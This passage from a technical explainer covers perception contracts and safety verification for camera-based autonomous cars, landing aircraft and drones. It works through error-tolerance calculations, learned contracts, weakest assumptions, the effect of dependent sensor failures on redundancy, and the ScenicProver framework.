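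| Change | Does the new contract refine the old one? | What needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| New network, same contract | Yes | Whether the new network satisfies it |
| Same guarantee in up to 15 mm of rain an hour, previously 10 mm | Yes | The detector's performance in the additional rain |
| Finds people at 60 m instead of 50 m, but needs a sharper camera | No | Whether the cars have that camera |
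| Higher average recall, but a lower minimum in fog | No | Whether the car is still safe in fog |

A lower overall miss rate can conceal new failures. Suppose the old network misses 700 of 10,000 labelled people and the new one misses 600. The new network may have found 350 of the people the old one missed, but missed 250 whom the old one found. This is an improvement if the contract limits only the overall miss rate. But if 200 of those 250 people were on unlit crossings and the contract sets a minimum detection rate there, the new network may fall below it. Developers can find these clusters by running both networks on the same images and examining every person that only the old network found.

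Refinement also doesn't protect against changes in anything the contract leaves out. Suppose engineers set the planner to ignore detections with confidence scores below 0.6, and the retrained network detects the same people but scores them around 0.5. The network still meets its limits on distance and misses, but the car no longer brakes for those people. The contract also needed a constraint on confidence scores, like the one described earlier.

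Frequent updates make it more likely that an inadequate network will eventually pass by luck. If developers require 95% confidence that a network meets its limit, a network that narrowly misses the limit still has nearly a 5% chance of passing. If they test 20 such networks independently and release any that pass, the chance of accepting at least one is about 64%. Developers can reduce this chance by setting a stricter threshold for each candidate or by retesting the selected network on data not used to select it.

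## How accurate must perception be for the controller to stay safe?

A retrained lane detector can be more accurate on average than the old one and still let the car leave its lane. An error of 30 cm hardly matters in the middle of the lane but may be too much at the edge. Developers therefore need to know which errors the controller can tolerate at each position in the lane, which they can work out from the controller and the vehicle rather than from a general accuracy target.

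A perception contract specifies, for each true state of the vehicle, which estimates perception may deliver without making the controller unsafe. The perception component guarantees that its estimates will be among those permitted, and the controller assumes that they are. The stopping-distance requirements for pedestrian detectors also came from the vehicle, but they concerned a single braking manoeuvre. A perception contract has to hold at every step of a loop in which each estimate affects where the vehicle will be when the camera takes its next image.

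### A car that drifts across its lane

Let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane, positive to the left, and suppose the car is safe as long as |x| ≤ 1. At each step, perception estimates the position as x + e, where e is the error. The controller moves the car back by k times this estimate, and a disturbance w, such as wind, pushes it by at most 0.2 in either direction. The next position is

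x′ = x − k(x + e) + w.

With k = 0.5, this becomes x′ = 0.5x − 0.5e + w, so

|x′| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.5|e| + 0.2.

The right-hand side is largest at the edge of the safe set, where |x| = 1. To keep it at or below 1 there, the error must satisfy

|e| ≤ 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6.

If every error is at most 0.6, a car that starts in the safe set is still in it after one step, and by the same argument after every later step. A set with this property is called an invariant.

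A low average error does not ensure that the car stays safe. Suppose a detector's error is usually 0.1 but occasionally −0.8 when the car is at x = 1. The controller then receives an estimate of 0.2 and moves the car back by only 0.1, to 0.9, and the wind can push it out by 0.2, to 1.1. A detector that is always wrong by 0.5 would keep the car safe, despite its larger average error.

The limit of 0.6 is stricter than necessary in most positions. At the centre of the lane, an error of −0.8 moves the car to 0.6 at most. The direction of the error also matters, because at the left edge an estimate too far to the left only makes the car steer back harder. The table shows three contracts that keep the car safe.

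| True position x | Same limit everywhere | Limit depends on position | Limit also depends on direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 to 0.6 | −1.6 to 1.6 | −1.6 to 1.6 |
| 0.5 | −0.6 to 0.6 | −1.1 to 1.1 | −1.1 to 2.1 |
| 1 | −0.6 to 0.6 | −0.6 to 0.6 | −0.6 to 2.6 |

The last column permits every error that the controller can tolerate, so a manufacturer that uses it will not reject an adequate detector.

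The limits depend on both the controller and the model of the vehicle. If engineers reduce k to 0.25 to make the steering gentler, the uniform limit falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and at k = 0.2 the controller tolerates no error. If the model allows gusts to push the car by 0.3 instead of 0.2, the original controller tolerates an error of only 0.4.

### Learning a contract from images

For a real vehicle, the permitted errors depend on several variables and are hard to derive by hand. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) presents software that derives them from images. The software starts with a controller that is provably safe when perception is perfect, and with the invariant used in that proof.

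The contract has to pass two checks, correctness and conformance. The contract is correct if every estimate it permits keeps the vehicle inside the invariant, and software can check this mathematically. The network conforms to the contract if its estimates are always among those permitted. If both hold, and the model of the vehicle includes everything the real vehicle can do, the system is safe.

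Conformance is the harder of the two to establish. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, point out that a perception contract relates the network's estimate to the true position from which the camera took the image, not to the image itself. Developers therefore do not have to define a lane marking in terms of pixels, but they also cannot prove conformance with tools that verify neural networks, so they have to test it on images with known positions.

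To find a contract, Astorga and colleagues run the network on such images and collect pairs of true and estimated values. They label a pair harmless if acting on the estimate preserves the invariant, and harmful otherwise. A learning program then builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no conditions, to separate the harmless pairs from the harmful ones. An optimisation program searches for a pair that the tree classifies as harmless but that breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the learning program adds this counterexample to its data and builds a new tree. The process repeats until the search finds no more counterexamples.

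The tests used two simulated vehicles. One was an electric car that follows a 4-metre-wide lane at about 10 km/h, using a network called LaneNet to estimate its heading and its distance from the centre of the lane. The training data for the car contained 24,144 pairs from roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. The other vehicle was a farm robot that drives between rows of crops 0.76 metres apart, with 7,733 training pairs from five kinds of field.

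The invariant originally required the car to get closer to the centre, or better aligned with it, at every step. When the car is almost exactly in the middle, even a tiny error can put the estimate on the wrong side and make the car steer slightly away. The method did not work well until Astorga and colleagues dropped the requirement near the centre. From the permitted starting positions, a car that satisfies the relaxed invariant still stays within about 1.23 metres of the centre, which is 2 metres from the lane boundary.

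They divided the positions and headings into regions and looked for a separate contract in each. The table gives the results with the relaxed invariant. Some contracts used only the errors in position and heading, while others used the true and estimated values separately.

| Vehicle | Values in the contract | Contracts found where all training estimates were harmless | Contracts found elsewhere |
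|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 2.8 m/s | Errors only | 30 of 30 regions | 8 of 10 |
| Car at 2.8 m/s | True and estimated values | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| Car at 2.5 to 3.0 m/s | Errors only | 28 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Car at 2.5 to 3.0 m/s | True and estimated values | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| Farm robot | Errors only | 14 of 14 | 4 of 11 |
| Farm robot | True and estimated values | 14 of 14 | 11 of 11 |

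The paper's text credits the contracts with separate values with all 30 regions at constant speed as well, but its tables give 26.

A contract in the last column covers only harmless estimates, and the network had already produced harmful ones in those regions, so the contract does not show that the vehicle is safe there. For example, when the car was near the edge of the road and facing away from the centre, LaneNet often failed and the controller drove it off the road. Developers can use such a contract to identify which errors they need to eliminate.

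One of the learned contracts applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre and already heading back towards it. It limits how far the estimate can lie to the right of the true position but not how far to the left, much like the last column of the one-dimensional example. An estimate 0.3 metres too far to the right is acceptable when the car is 1.1 metres from the centre and heading about 6 degrees inwards, but not when it is 0.7 metres away. People can read such conditions, but Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write them.

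They then tested the contracts on 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. In the regions where all training estimates had been harmless, the contracts classified 99.9% of new estimates correctly as harmless or harmful. Elsewhere, they classified 80% to 89% correctly. These figures don't measure how often LaneNet met the contracts, because rejecting a harmful estimate counts as a correct classification. Most of the mistakes should be harmless estimates that the contracts rejected, since the search for counterexamples is meant to prevent them from accepting harmful ones. The search is not a complete proof, though, because Astorga and colleagues accepted a contract when the optimisation program returned only counterexamples caused by rounding and approximation.

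Checking estimates against a contract can reveal dangerous errors that tests of the car's behaviour would miss. In one test image, the car was in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, but LaneNet found only two lanes and placed the car in the left one. At low speed the mistake did not break the invariant, so a test that checked only the car's position would have passed. The estimate still violated the contract because the same mistake would break the invariant at a higher speed.

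### Where can the aircraft land?

The contracts for the car and the robot covered a fixed set of conditions. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) also search for the conditions in which a system works. They applied their algorithm, DaRePC, to an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through a series of gates, both in simulation.

The aircraft approaches from 2.3 km away and 120 metres up, on a slope of 3 degrees. A network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation estimates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. To land safely, the aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point. The simulation varies the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

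DaRePC samples positions and lighting conditions and fits a contract to the network's estimates. For each true state, the contract permits all estimates within some distance of a central value, and both the value and the distance depend on the state. Another program then calculates everywhere the aircraft could go if the contract permits every estimate it receives. If some of these paths leave the boxes, DaRePC divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes lighting conditions that produce large errors and fits a new contract. If all the paths in a group are outside the boxes at some moment, it reports a counterexample.

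The fitted contract does not have to include every sampled estimate, only a chosen fraction. Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, to decide how many samples they need. To be confident with probability 1 − δ that the true fraction is at most ε below the sampled one, they need

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

For the aircraft, ε = 1% and δ = 0.1% give about 34,500 samples, which was rounded up to 40,000. The table shows the results for both vehicles.

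| | Aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions varied | Ambient light, sun angle | Fog, ambient light |
| Target fraction of estimates inside the contract | 90% | 70% |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Fraction reached in the samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Fraction in new runs under accepted conditions | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs under accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs under excluded conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

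The accepted lighting conditions for the aircraft depended on the combination of ambient light and sun angle. The system usually failed in dim light, but at some sun angles the sun made up for the lack of ambient light. At similar angles in normal ambient light, glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. An engineer who listed only minimum and maximum values for each parameter would have missed both effects.

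The starting position mattered too. DaRePC accepted approaches that started at altitudes between 118 and 122 metres. When Li and colleagues allowed a larger set of starting positions, with altitudes from 100 to 140 metres, DaRePC found a group of positions and lighting conditions from which all 30 simulated landings failed.

The safety proof assumes that every estimate lies inside the contract, but about 410 of the roughly 30,000 estimates from the 30 safe landings fell outside it, nearly 14 per landing. If such errors were independent, only about one landing in a million would have none. The aircraft still landed safely each time, probably because the errors were small or brief enough for it to recover, but the proof does not cover that recovery. Without the proof, the 30 safe landings show only that the failure rate is below about 10%, at 95% confidence.

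A smaller problem is that Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a contract fixed before sampling, whereas DaRePC fits the contract to the same samples it uses to measure conformance. A separate test set would solve this, and the new runs partly serve as one.

### From staying safe to getting closer

Sometimes a controller must both keep an aircraft within a safe region and return it to its intended path if it starts slightly off course. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) requires the controller to bring the aircraft close to that path and keep it there. The paper uses a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from where it should be. If the function's value keeps falling whenever the system is outside a target region, the system must approach that region.

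The car from the one-dimensional example shows how this changes the requirement. To get closer to the centre at every step, it needs |x′| < |x|, which is certain when

|e| < |x| − 0.4.

At |x| = 1 the permitted error is just under 0.6, as before. But at |x| = 0.5 it is just under 0.1, whereas the safety contract permits 1.1. Once the car is within 0.4 of the centre, even perfect perception cannot guarantee further progress against the wind. If the error never exceeds 0.2, the car gets closer until it is about 0.6 from the centre. Perception must therefore be most accurate near the target, and its error limits how small the target region can be.

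The target for the aircraft is to stay within 3.6 metres of the intended path. The Lyapunov function is half the squared position error plus terms for errors in orientation, so the target region contains all states with a value of at most 3.6²/2 = 6.48. The DaReLPC algorithm fits a contract, divides the states into small cells and calculates an upper bound on the function's rate of change in each cell. If these bounds don't guarantee that the function decreases everywhere outside the target region, the algorithm removes some of the environmental conditions and tries again.

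Li and colleagues tested their method on rendered images with varying ambient light and sun angle, and on Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare with varying brightness and snow. In both cases, the method found a contract and a set of conditions under which, by their analysis, the landing system is stable. These conditions form a small operational design domain (ODD), derived from analysing the system rather than from an engineer's list.

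This result has the same gap as the earlier landing study. By definition, a Lyapunov perception contract must include every estimate the network can produce in the accepted conditions. The fitting algorithm only makes it likely that the contract includes a chosen fraction of them, so the stability proof depends on a condition that the algorithm does not establish.

### A requirement that does not depend on the network

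DaRePC and DaReLPC fit their contracts to the errors of one particular network. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead derive the condition that any network must meet to keep a taxiing aircraft on the taxiway. They calculate this condition, called the weakest assumption, from the controller and the aircraft alone. The networks that satisfy it are exactly those that would be safe in the system.

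In this analysis, the controller and the aircraft's movement form one component, and the camera and the network form another. Assumption A is what the first component needs from the second.

To calculate A, they describe the positions and commands as a finite set of states and transitions. They first check that the aircraft stays on the taxiway with perfect perception, to catch controller errors early. They then mark every state in which the aircraft has left the taxiway and work backwards, marking states from which no report by the network could keep it on the taxiway. The weakest assumption forbids the reports that lead to a marked state.

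In a small invented example, an aircraft can be at the left, centre or right of a taxiway. The controller moves it one position right after the report "left", one position left after "right", and straight ahead after "centre".

| True position | Report "left" | Report "centre" | Report "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Moves to centre | Stays left | Leaves the taxiway |
| Centre | Moves right | Stays in the centre | Moves left |
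| Right | Leaves the taxiway | Stays right | Moves to centre |

The weakest assumption is that the network never outputs "right" when the aircraft is on the left, or "left" when it is on the right. A network that always output "centre" would satisfy this assumption, although the controller would then never steer the aircraft back to the centre line. The assumption ensures only the property the engineers asked for, so a requirement to follow the centre line would need its own analysis.

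A monitor in the aircraft cannot check this assumption directly because it does not know the true position. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also generate assumptions that refer only to the network's reports. If the aircraft in the example is known to start in the centre, the monitor can calculate the aircraft's position from the reports, because each one causes a known movement. The monitor would permit a report of "right" once but not twice in a row. If the starting position is unknown, a report of either "left" or "right" could send the aircraft off the taxiway, so the monitor has to reject both, even when the report is correct. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove in general that removing information from the assumption can only make it stricter. To find out how restrictive a monitor would be in practice, they use the network's measured error rates to calculate how likely the monitor is to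 raise an alarm.

The weakest assumption depends only on the controller and the aircraft, so it remains valid when developers retrain the network. A contract fitted to the old network may need refitting, but it includes information that the weakest assumption lacks, such as the lighting in which that network works. Manufacturers could require any network they buy to satisfy the weakest assumption, and they could use a fitted contract to decide when the aircraft may fly.

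The contract software Pacti can also derive the requirement. Mitra and colleagues explain that it can take the quotient of a system contract by the controller's contract and accepts a minimum probability of success for the system. The resulting contract permits occasional harmful perception errors instead of forbidding them all.

### Correcting estimates on the road

A perception contract maps each true state to the permitted estimates, but during a drive the car has only the estimate. Its software therefore needs the reverse mapping, from the estimate to all the true states that could have produced it. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) introduced contracts that give the possible error for each perceived value, so that the controller can allow for it.

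*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses this idea to change the controller's input. A neural network trained on simulated data estimates the set of possible true states, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. If perception estimates that the car ahead is 30 metres away, but the true distance could be anywhere from 22 to 35 metres, the controller brakes as if it were 22.

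Miao and colleagues tested the correction in a simulator, on cars that follow a lane and keep their distance from the car in front, in different weather and on different roads. They selected 45 scenarios in which the original system had become unsafe. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them, or 73%, and the corrected drives took 2.8% longer on average. The 73% does not estimate how safe the corrected car is in general, because the original system had failed in all 45 scenarios. Miao and colleagues suggest that the other 12 may have failed because the true state lay outside the calculated set. The correction cannot help in that case, since the controller never considers the car's actual state.

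### From two parameters to an airport

The landing studies varied two environmental parameters at a time. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) lists many more for vision-based landing, including temperature, wind, visibility, precipitation, sensor noise, and the slope and roughness of the runway. Each added parameter multiplies the number of combinations to sample, just as it multiplies the number of situations in an operational profile. Miao and colleagues rely on experts to choose the most important factors.

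The approaches that Li and colleagues found safe in *Refining Perception Contracts* also covered a narrow range, starting within 5 metres of the centre line and 2 metres of the intended altitude. By comparison, *LARD 2.0* (2026), a dataset for vision-based landing, covers flight paths up to 3 degrees to either side of the runway and between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees above it. At a distance of 2.3 km, that is about 120 metres to either side and an altitude of roughly 70 to 210 metres.

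Every conformance test also needs the true position. A simulator provides it exactly, but on a real road or runway developers have to measure it with separate instruments, whose errors reduce the margin. If the contract permits an error of 0.6 metres and the instrument can be off by up to 0.1 metres, the measured error must be at most 0.5 metres to show that an estimate is acceptable.

Simulated images can differ from real ones in ways that affect the network, such as by lacking tyre marks on the runway or dirt on the lens. Google Earth images are closer to what the aircraft's camera would capture, but they come from other cameras. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reported that Boeing planned to test the approach on an experimental aircraft. A flight with accurate position instruments would show directly how often the network's estimates fall outside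 the contract. Even a 1% rate would mean about ten violations in a landing with 1,000 estimates.

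## Do the guarantees still hold when components are combined?

With strict contracts, a manufacturer can work out what an assembly guarantees from the contracts of its parts. A learned component satisfies its contract only with some probability, and the separate probabilities for two parts do not determine the probability that both satisfy their contracts. Suppose a detector and a planner each satisfy their contracts in 99% of runs. Both do so in 99% of runs if they always fail in the same runs, but in only 98% if they never fail in the same run.

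Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that each part breaks its contract. However the failures are related,

P(at least one fails) ≤ q₁ + q₂.

Adding the parts' failure probabilities gives an upper limit on the probability that at least one fails, which mathematicians call the union bound. Multiplying their success probabilities gives a more exact answer, but only if the failures are independent, meaning that one part's failure doesn't change the probability of another's. In a chain of parts that must all work, the two results differ little. If ten parts each fail in 0.1% of runs, addition gives a failure rate of at most 1% for the chain, and multiplication gives 0.996%. The bound is loose only when failures tend to coincide, since the chain's true failure rate could then be as low as 0.1%.

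The guarantee for redundant parts, by contrast, depends on whether they fail independently. If a car reacts when either its camera or its radar detects a pedestrian, it misses the pedestrian only when both sensors do. Without independence, the manufacturer can claim only that the sensors miss a pedestrian together no more often than the better one does alone, so the second sensor doesn't improve the guarantee. Assuming independence is tempting because it lets the manufacturer multiply the two miss rates, which gives a far smaller figure.

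### Two sensors in fog

Suppose two sensors each miss 60% of objects in fog and 0.4% otherwise, and 1% of the objects they meet are in fog. Each sensor then misses about 1% overall. If their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both miss together with probability

0.01 × 0.6² + 0.99 × 0.004² ≈ 0.36%.

Squaring the overall miss rate gives 0.01%, which is too low by a factor of 36. The table compares the two ways of combining the sensors.

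| Arrangement | Failure rate with no assumption about dependence | Failure rate if independent | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must detect the object | At most 1.99% | 1.98% | 1.63% |
| One detection is enough | At most 1.00% | 0.01% | 0.36% |

Dependence slightly improves the result in the first row but makes the result in the second row much worse. The second sensor detects 99% of all objects but only 64% of the objects the first sensor misses, because most of those are in fog.

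The difference between 0.36% and 0.01% is the covariance of the two miss rates across the weather conditions. It is positive when the same conditions are hard for both sensors, but it can also be negative. If the second sensor had its high miss rate in tunnels instead of fog, with the same percentages, both sensors would miss together only 0.006% of the time, less than the 0.01% predicted by independence. Two sensors with different weaknesses can therefore miss together less often than two sensors with lower miss rates but the same weaknesses.

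Separate contracts for each situation solve part of the problem. The manufacturer can multiply the two sensors' miss rates separately for fog and for clear weather, then weight each product by how often that weather occurs. But the sensors' misses may still be dependent within a situation. Fog varies in density, for example, and the densest patches may cause both sensors to miss.

The same error arises with successive camera frames. If a detector misses 1% of people per frame and its misses are independent across frames, it will miss a person in five consecutive frames once in ten billion cases. With the fog figures, the probability is at least 0.01 × 0.6⁵, or about one in 1,300. This still assumes that misses are independent across frames within fog. If the detector misses the same people in every frame, checking five frames doesn't reduce the probability of a miss.

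### How much testing can redundancy save?

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) argue that direct statistical evidence of better-than-human driving would take more labelled data than anyone can currently afford. A common alternative is to test redundant subsystems separately, which they note is especially efficient when the subsystems' errors are independent.

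*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the saving. It describes the framework behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. In the paper's example, the car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a lidar and a radar) detect a pedestrian, so a single sensor can neither prevent a necessary stop nor cause an unnecessary one.

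In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. For k misses in n encounters, Werling and colleagues estimate the miss probability as (k + 1)/(n + 2), which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

A test of the whole car would need about 100,000 stops without a failure to support the same estimate, so the architecture reduces the data needed by a factor of about 100.

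The reduction in testing grows as the requirement gets stricter. In a second example, another vehicle has stopped partly in the car's lane, which happens about once in 50 hours. A collision would cause severe injury in 10% of cases, and the permitted rate of such injuries is 10⁻⁹ per hour. The system may therefore fail in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of these encounters. Demonstrating this directly would take about 2 million trials. By the formula above, three independent channels would each need about 2,450 encounters without a miss, roughly 800 times fewer.

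Both savings require failures to be independent. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a condition that defeats at least two sensors at once, the failure probability in the first example rises from about 1 in 90,000 to about 1 in 9,000. A test of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of including no such condition, so it could easily appear to support the low figure even when that figure is wrong. Ruling out such conditions by testing alone would take about as many encounters as testing the whole car, which the architecture was meant to avoid.

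Werling and colleagues state the assumption and, in their first example, justify it by the sensors' different physical principles. In the second, they call the channels "(mostly) independent". They also specify separate training data for each channel to make simultaneous failures less likely. They assume that the car monitors for extreme weather and component failures, and responds by handing over to the driver or performing a risk-minimising manoeuvre.

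The weather monitor may matter more than the vote. If three sensors each had the 60% miss rate in fog from the earlier example, at least two would miss in about 65% of foggy encounters, so voting would perform slightly worse in fog than a single sensor. The vote would lower the overall miss rate only from 1% to 0.65%, instead of the 0.03% expected if the sensors failed independently. A monitor that reliably kept the car out of fog would remove nearly all of the remaining misses.

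An error in anything the channels share can also make all of them fail. In the second example, a channel requests braking only if it finds the other vehicle inside the car's own lane. If all three channels use the same wrong lane estimate, they can detect the vehicle correctly and still fail to request braking. Werling and colleagues leave errors in the lane estimate out of this simplified example, but their full framework includes an analysis of dependent performance and simulations of the hazardous scenarios. They also warn that they chose their numbers for explanation, so the factor of 100 illustrates what independence would save and was not measured on BMW's car.

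Their framework also describes each channel by the distance at which it detects the obstacle, rather than by a yes-or-no guarantee, because a late detection may still make a collision slower, or prevent one if the car is slow. Under a contract that requires detection at 50 metres, detection at 49 metres would count as a complete failure.

### Probabilities inside the contract

In Li and colleagues' stochastic contracts, the probability is part of the assumption or guarantee. A system therefore either satisfies the contract or does not, and the usual definitions of consistency, compatibility and refinement still apply.

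This makes the contract easier to handle, but it does not supply the missing information about dependence. If one component guarantees a small distance error and another guarantees a short braking delay, each with probability 99%, together they guarantee only that both occur with probability at least 98%.

The same limit applies over time. In Li and colleagues' language, a probability refers to the system's variables at one moment, and operators such as "always" repeat the statement for every moment. A component might keep its error within tolerance with probability 99.9% at each of 100 moments. The probability that it does so for the whole run could be from 90% to 99.9%, and is higher when the violations are concentrated in fewer runs. For a braking system, the probability for the whole run usually matters more.

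Li and colleagues designed their algorithms for linear systems with random disturbances, and their applications include controllers for electric power on aircraft. Exact calculations are often impossible even for these systems, so the algorithms use a stricter and a looser version of each condition. If the stricter version has a solution, the contract is consistent. If the looser version has none, the contract is inconsistent. If only the looser version has a solution, the result is inconclusive. To use the method with a camera-based detector, engineers would have to replace the neural network with a statistical model of its errors, including how those errors depend on fog and persist from frame to frame.

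### Proofs that cover some of the inputs

Guarantees can be combined without probabilities by chaining proofs. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) proposed combining proofs about a neural network with proofs about the rest of the system. In the simplest version, engineers prove that the conventional part satisfies property P if assumption A holds, and that the network satisfies A. It follows that the whole system satisfies P.

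Their example is a car that must stop within 3 seconds when a traffic light is red. The contract for the brakes and the vehicle assumes that the network has classified the light as red and guarantees that the car stops in time. The network's contract covers small regions of images. It uses proofs, like those described earlier, that every image within a set distance of a known image gets the same label.

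An algorithm finds the regions by grouping training images that lie close together and have the same label. If a verification program can't prove that the network gives every image in a region that label, it may still rule out particular mistakes. For example, the car might tolerate a network that sometimes labels a green light as yellow, provided it never labels a red one as green.

Păsăreanu and colleagues carried out their proofs on a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and the traffic-light example is only an illustration. Each of the system's networks receives five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, whereas a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million. They started from about 2.7 million inputs with known correct answers and proved 177 regions of inputs safe. In 125 of them, the network could not give any wrong answer, and in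 the other 52 it could not give particular wrong answers.

Păsăreanu and colleagues recognise that their combined proof covers only images inside the proven regions, so they propose a run-time guard that detects any other image and triggers a safe action. The value of the proof therefore depends on how often the guard intervenes. If the regions covered 80% of the images a car encounters, the guard would reject one image in five, and the car would be safe but hardly usable.

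### ScenicProver

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines proofs of this kind with tests and assumptions in one calculation. It builds on Scenic, a programming language for describing random driving scenes. A Scenic program might specify how often it snows and how wide the car ahead is. Users then describe the system's components, which can range from readable code to a black-box neural network, and write a contract for each.

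The contracts use temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "next" to ordinary conditions. One contract for an emergency braking system requires the next throttle command to be −1 (full braking) whenever the measured distance is at most a safety buffer plus the permitted sensor error. Conditions can refer to anything in the simulated scene, including the true positions of objects.

ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence, each of which gives a lower bound on the probability that a contract holds:

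- Simulated tests give a bound p at a chosen confidence c, such as 99.9%.
- A proof that a computer has checked gives p = 1. ScenicProver uses Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs.
- An assumption gives whatever p and c the user states, for example from a supplier's specification.

When two contracts with bounds p₁ and p₂ must both hold, ScenicProver gives the combination a bound of

p₁ + p₂ − 1,

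which is the union bound again and needs no assumption about whether failures coincide. It does multiply the confidences, which requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent. This matters little at high confidence, because two results at 99.9% give 99.8% whether one multiplies the confidences or adds the doubts. A mistake in the simulator that affected both tests would be a bigger problem.

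Vin and colleagues also introduce an operation called weak merge, for contracts that cover different conditions. Suppose engineers can prove that a system works in sunshine but have to test it in rain. Weak merge counts every sunny scene as a success without simulating it and uses all the simulations for rainy scenes. It then weights the two results by how often each condition occurs.

In the first case study, a car must keep a minimum distance from the car ahead. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three. The radar's supplier guarantees a limited error if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's supplier does so if there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, the median is accurate whatever the camera reports, because it can't fall outside the range between the radar and laser readings. Like BMW's two-out-of-three rule, the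 median tolerates one bad sensor, but the argument doesn't assume that sensor errors are independent, because it relies on strict guarantees from the other two sensors.

Both guarantees applied in 35% of the scenes, so ScenicProver tested only the other 65%. The table shows the results after eight hours of simulation, including those from a second case study in which a drone flies along a wall in wind.

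| | Emergency braking | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scenes covered by proof and supplier guarantees | 35% | 53% |
| Lower bound with tests alone | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Lower bound with ScenicProver | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The drone result is consistent with a simple calculation. If no simulated flight failed, a bound of 99.61% requires about 1,770 flights. If only 47% of the scenes need simulation, the same simulation time is enough for about 3,760 scenes, which would raise the bound to roughly 99.8%.

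The improvement for emergency braking is harder to explain. ScenicProver reached a better bound in 15 minutes than tests alone did in eight hours, but skipping 35% of the scenes increases the number covered by only about half. The ordinary tests may have recorded failures in scenes that count as safe under the supplier guarantees. The simulated radar fails more often as the car ahead gets narrower, and it may sometimes fail on a wide car too. If so, assuming that the guarantees hold would have hidden real failures of the simulated system. A manufacturer could check this by simulating a sample of the scenes that the proof covers.

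Vin and colleagues also assumed that the brakes slow the car as specified in at least 99% of cases. Because the components' failure bounds add, no amount of perception testing could raise the overall bound above 99%. Engineers can use such a calculation to find which component limits the result. Here, they would eventually have to gather better evidence about the brakes.

Neither case study included a neural network that processes images. The simulated sensors add errors to the true distance or position, and the camera adds only a little random noise. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality, and a larger industrial example, to future work. They wrote the proofs for the braking system by hand, which took considerable time, while an AI coding tool wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. A mistake by the tool could not produce a false result, because ScenicProver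 generates the statement to prove and Lean checks the proof.

### When the planner changes what the camera sees

A detector's inputs depend partly on how the car drives. Suppose planner A follows lorries at 40 metres and planner B follows them at 15 metres, so the lorry hides more of the pavement with planner B. When the car first needs to detect them, 10% of pedestrians are largely hidden with planner A and 40% with planner B. If the detector misses 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of the others, as in the KITTI results reported earlier, its overall miss rate is 5.4% with planner A and 12.6% with planner B. A contract that permits a 7% miss rate therefore holds only with planner A, even though the network, the streets and the weather are the same.

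An operational profile measured with one planner may therefore be wrong for another. ScenicProver's tests estimate how often a contract holds over the runs that the whole system produces, and a new planner leads to different runs. Engineers would have to repeat the perception tests even if only the planner had changed. Vin and colleagues argue that only the changed components need new tests or proofs, which is true of a proof about perception because it covers every possible run.

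The effect can also feed back to the first component. If a better detector allows the planner to drive faster, the detector receives more blurred images and has less time to detect each pedestrian, so it may lose some of the improvement. The manufacturer would have to measure the detector's performance again with the new planner to find out how much.

Engineers can limit the problem by accounting for the planner's influence in the contract. In the warehouse robot described by Damera and colleagues, the perception contract assumes that the robot turns no faster than 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees) a second while a person is in view. It guarantees that perception overstates the distance to that person by at most 0.30 metres and that perception's reports are at most 0.40 seconds old. Any controller that respects the turning limit can use this guarantee. If a guarantee holds only on average, the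 contract would also have to limit how often the planner creates each situation, for example by requiring a minimum following distance.

### Systems without an internal interface

All of these methods require a boundary between components. An end-to-end driving model is a single network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking, or into a path for the car to follow. It does not have to produce a list of pedestrians at any point, so engineers have nowhere to attach a detector's guarantee or a planner's assumption. Some such models also output detections for people to inspect, but a contract for those detections provides little evidence of safety if the model can steer without using them.

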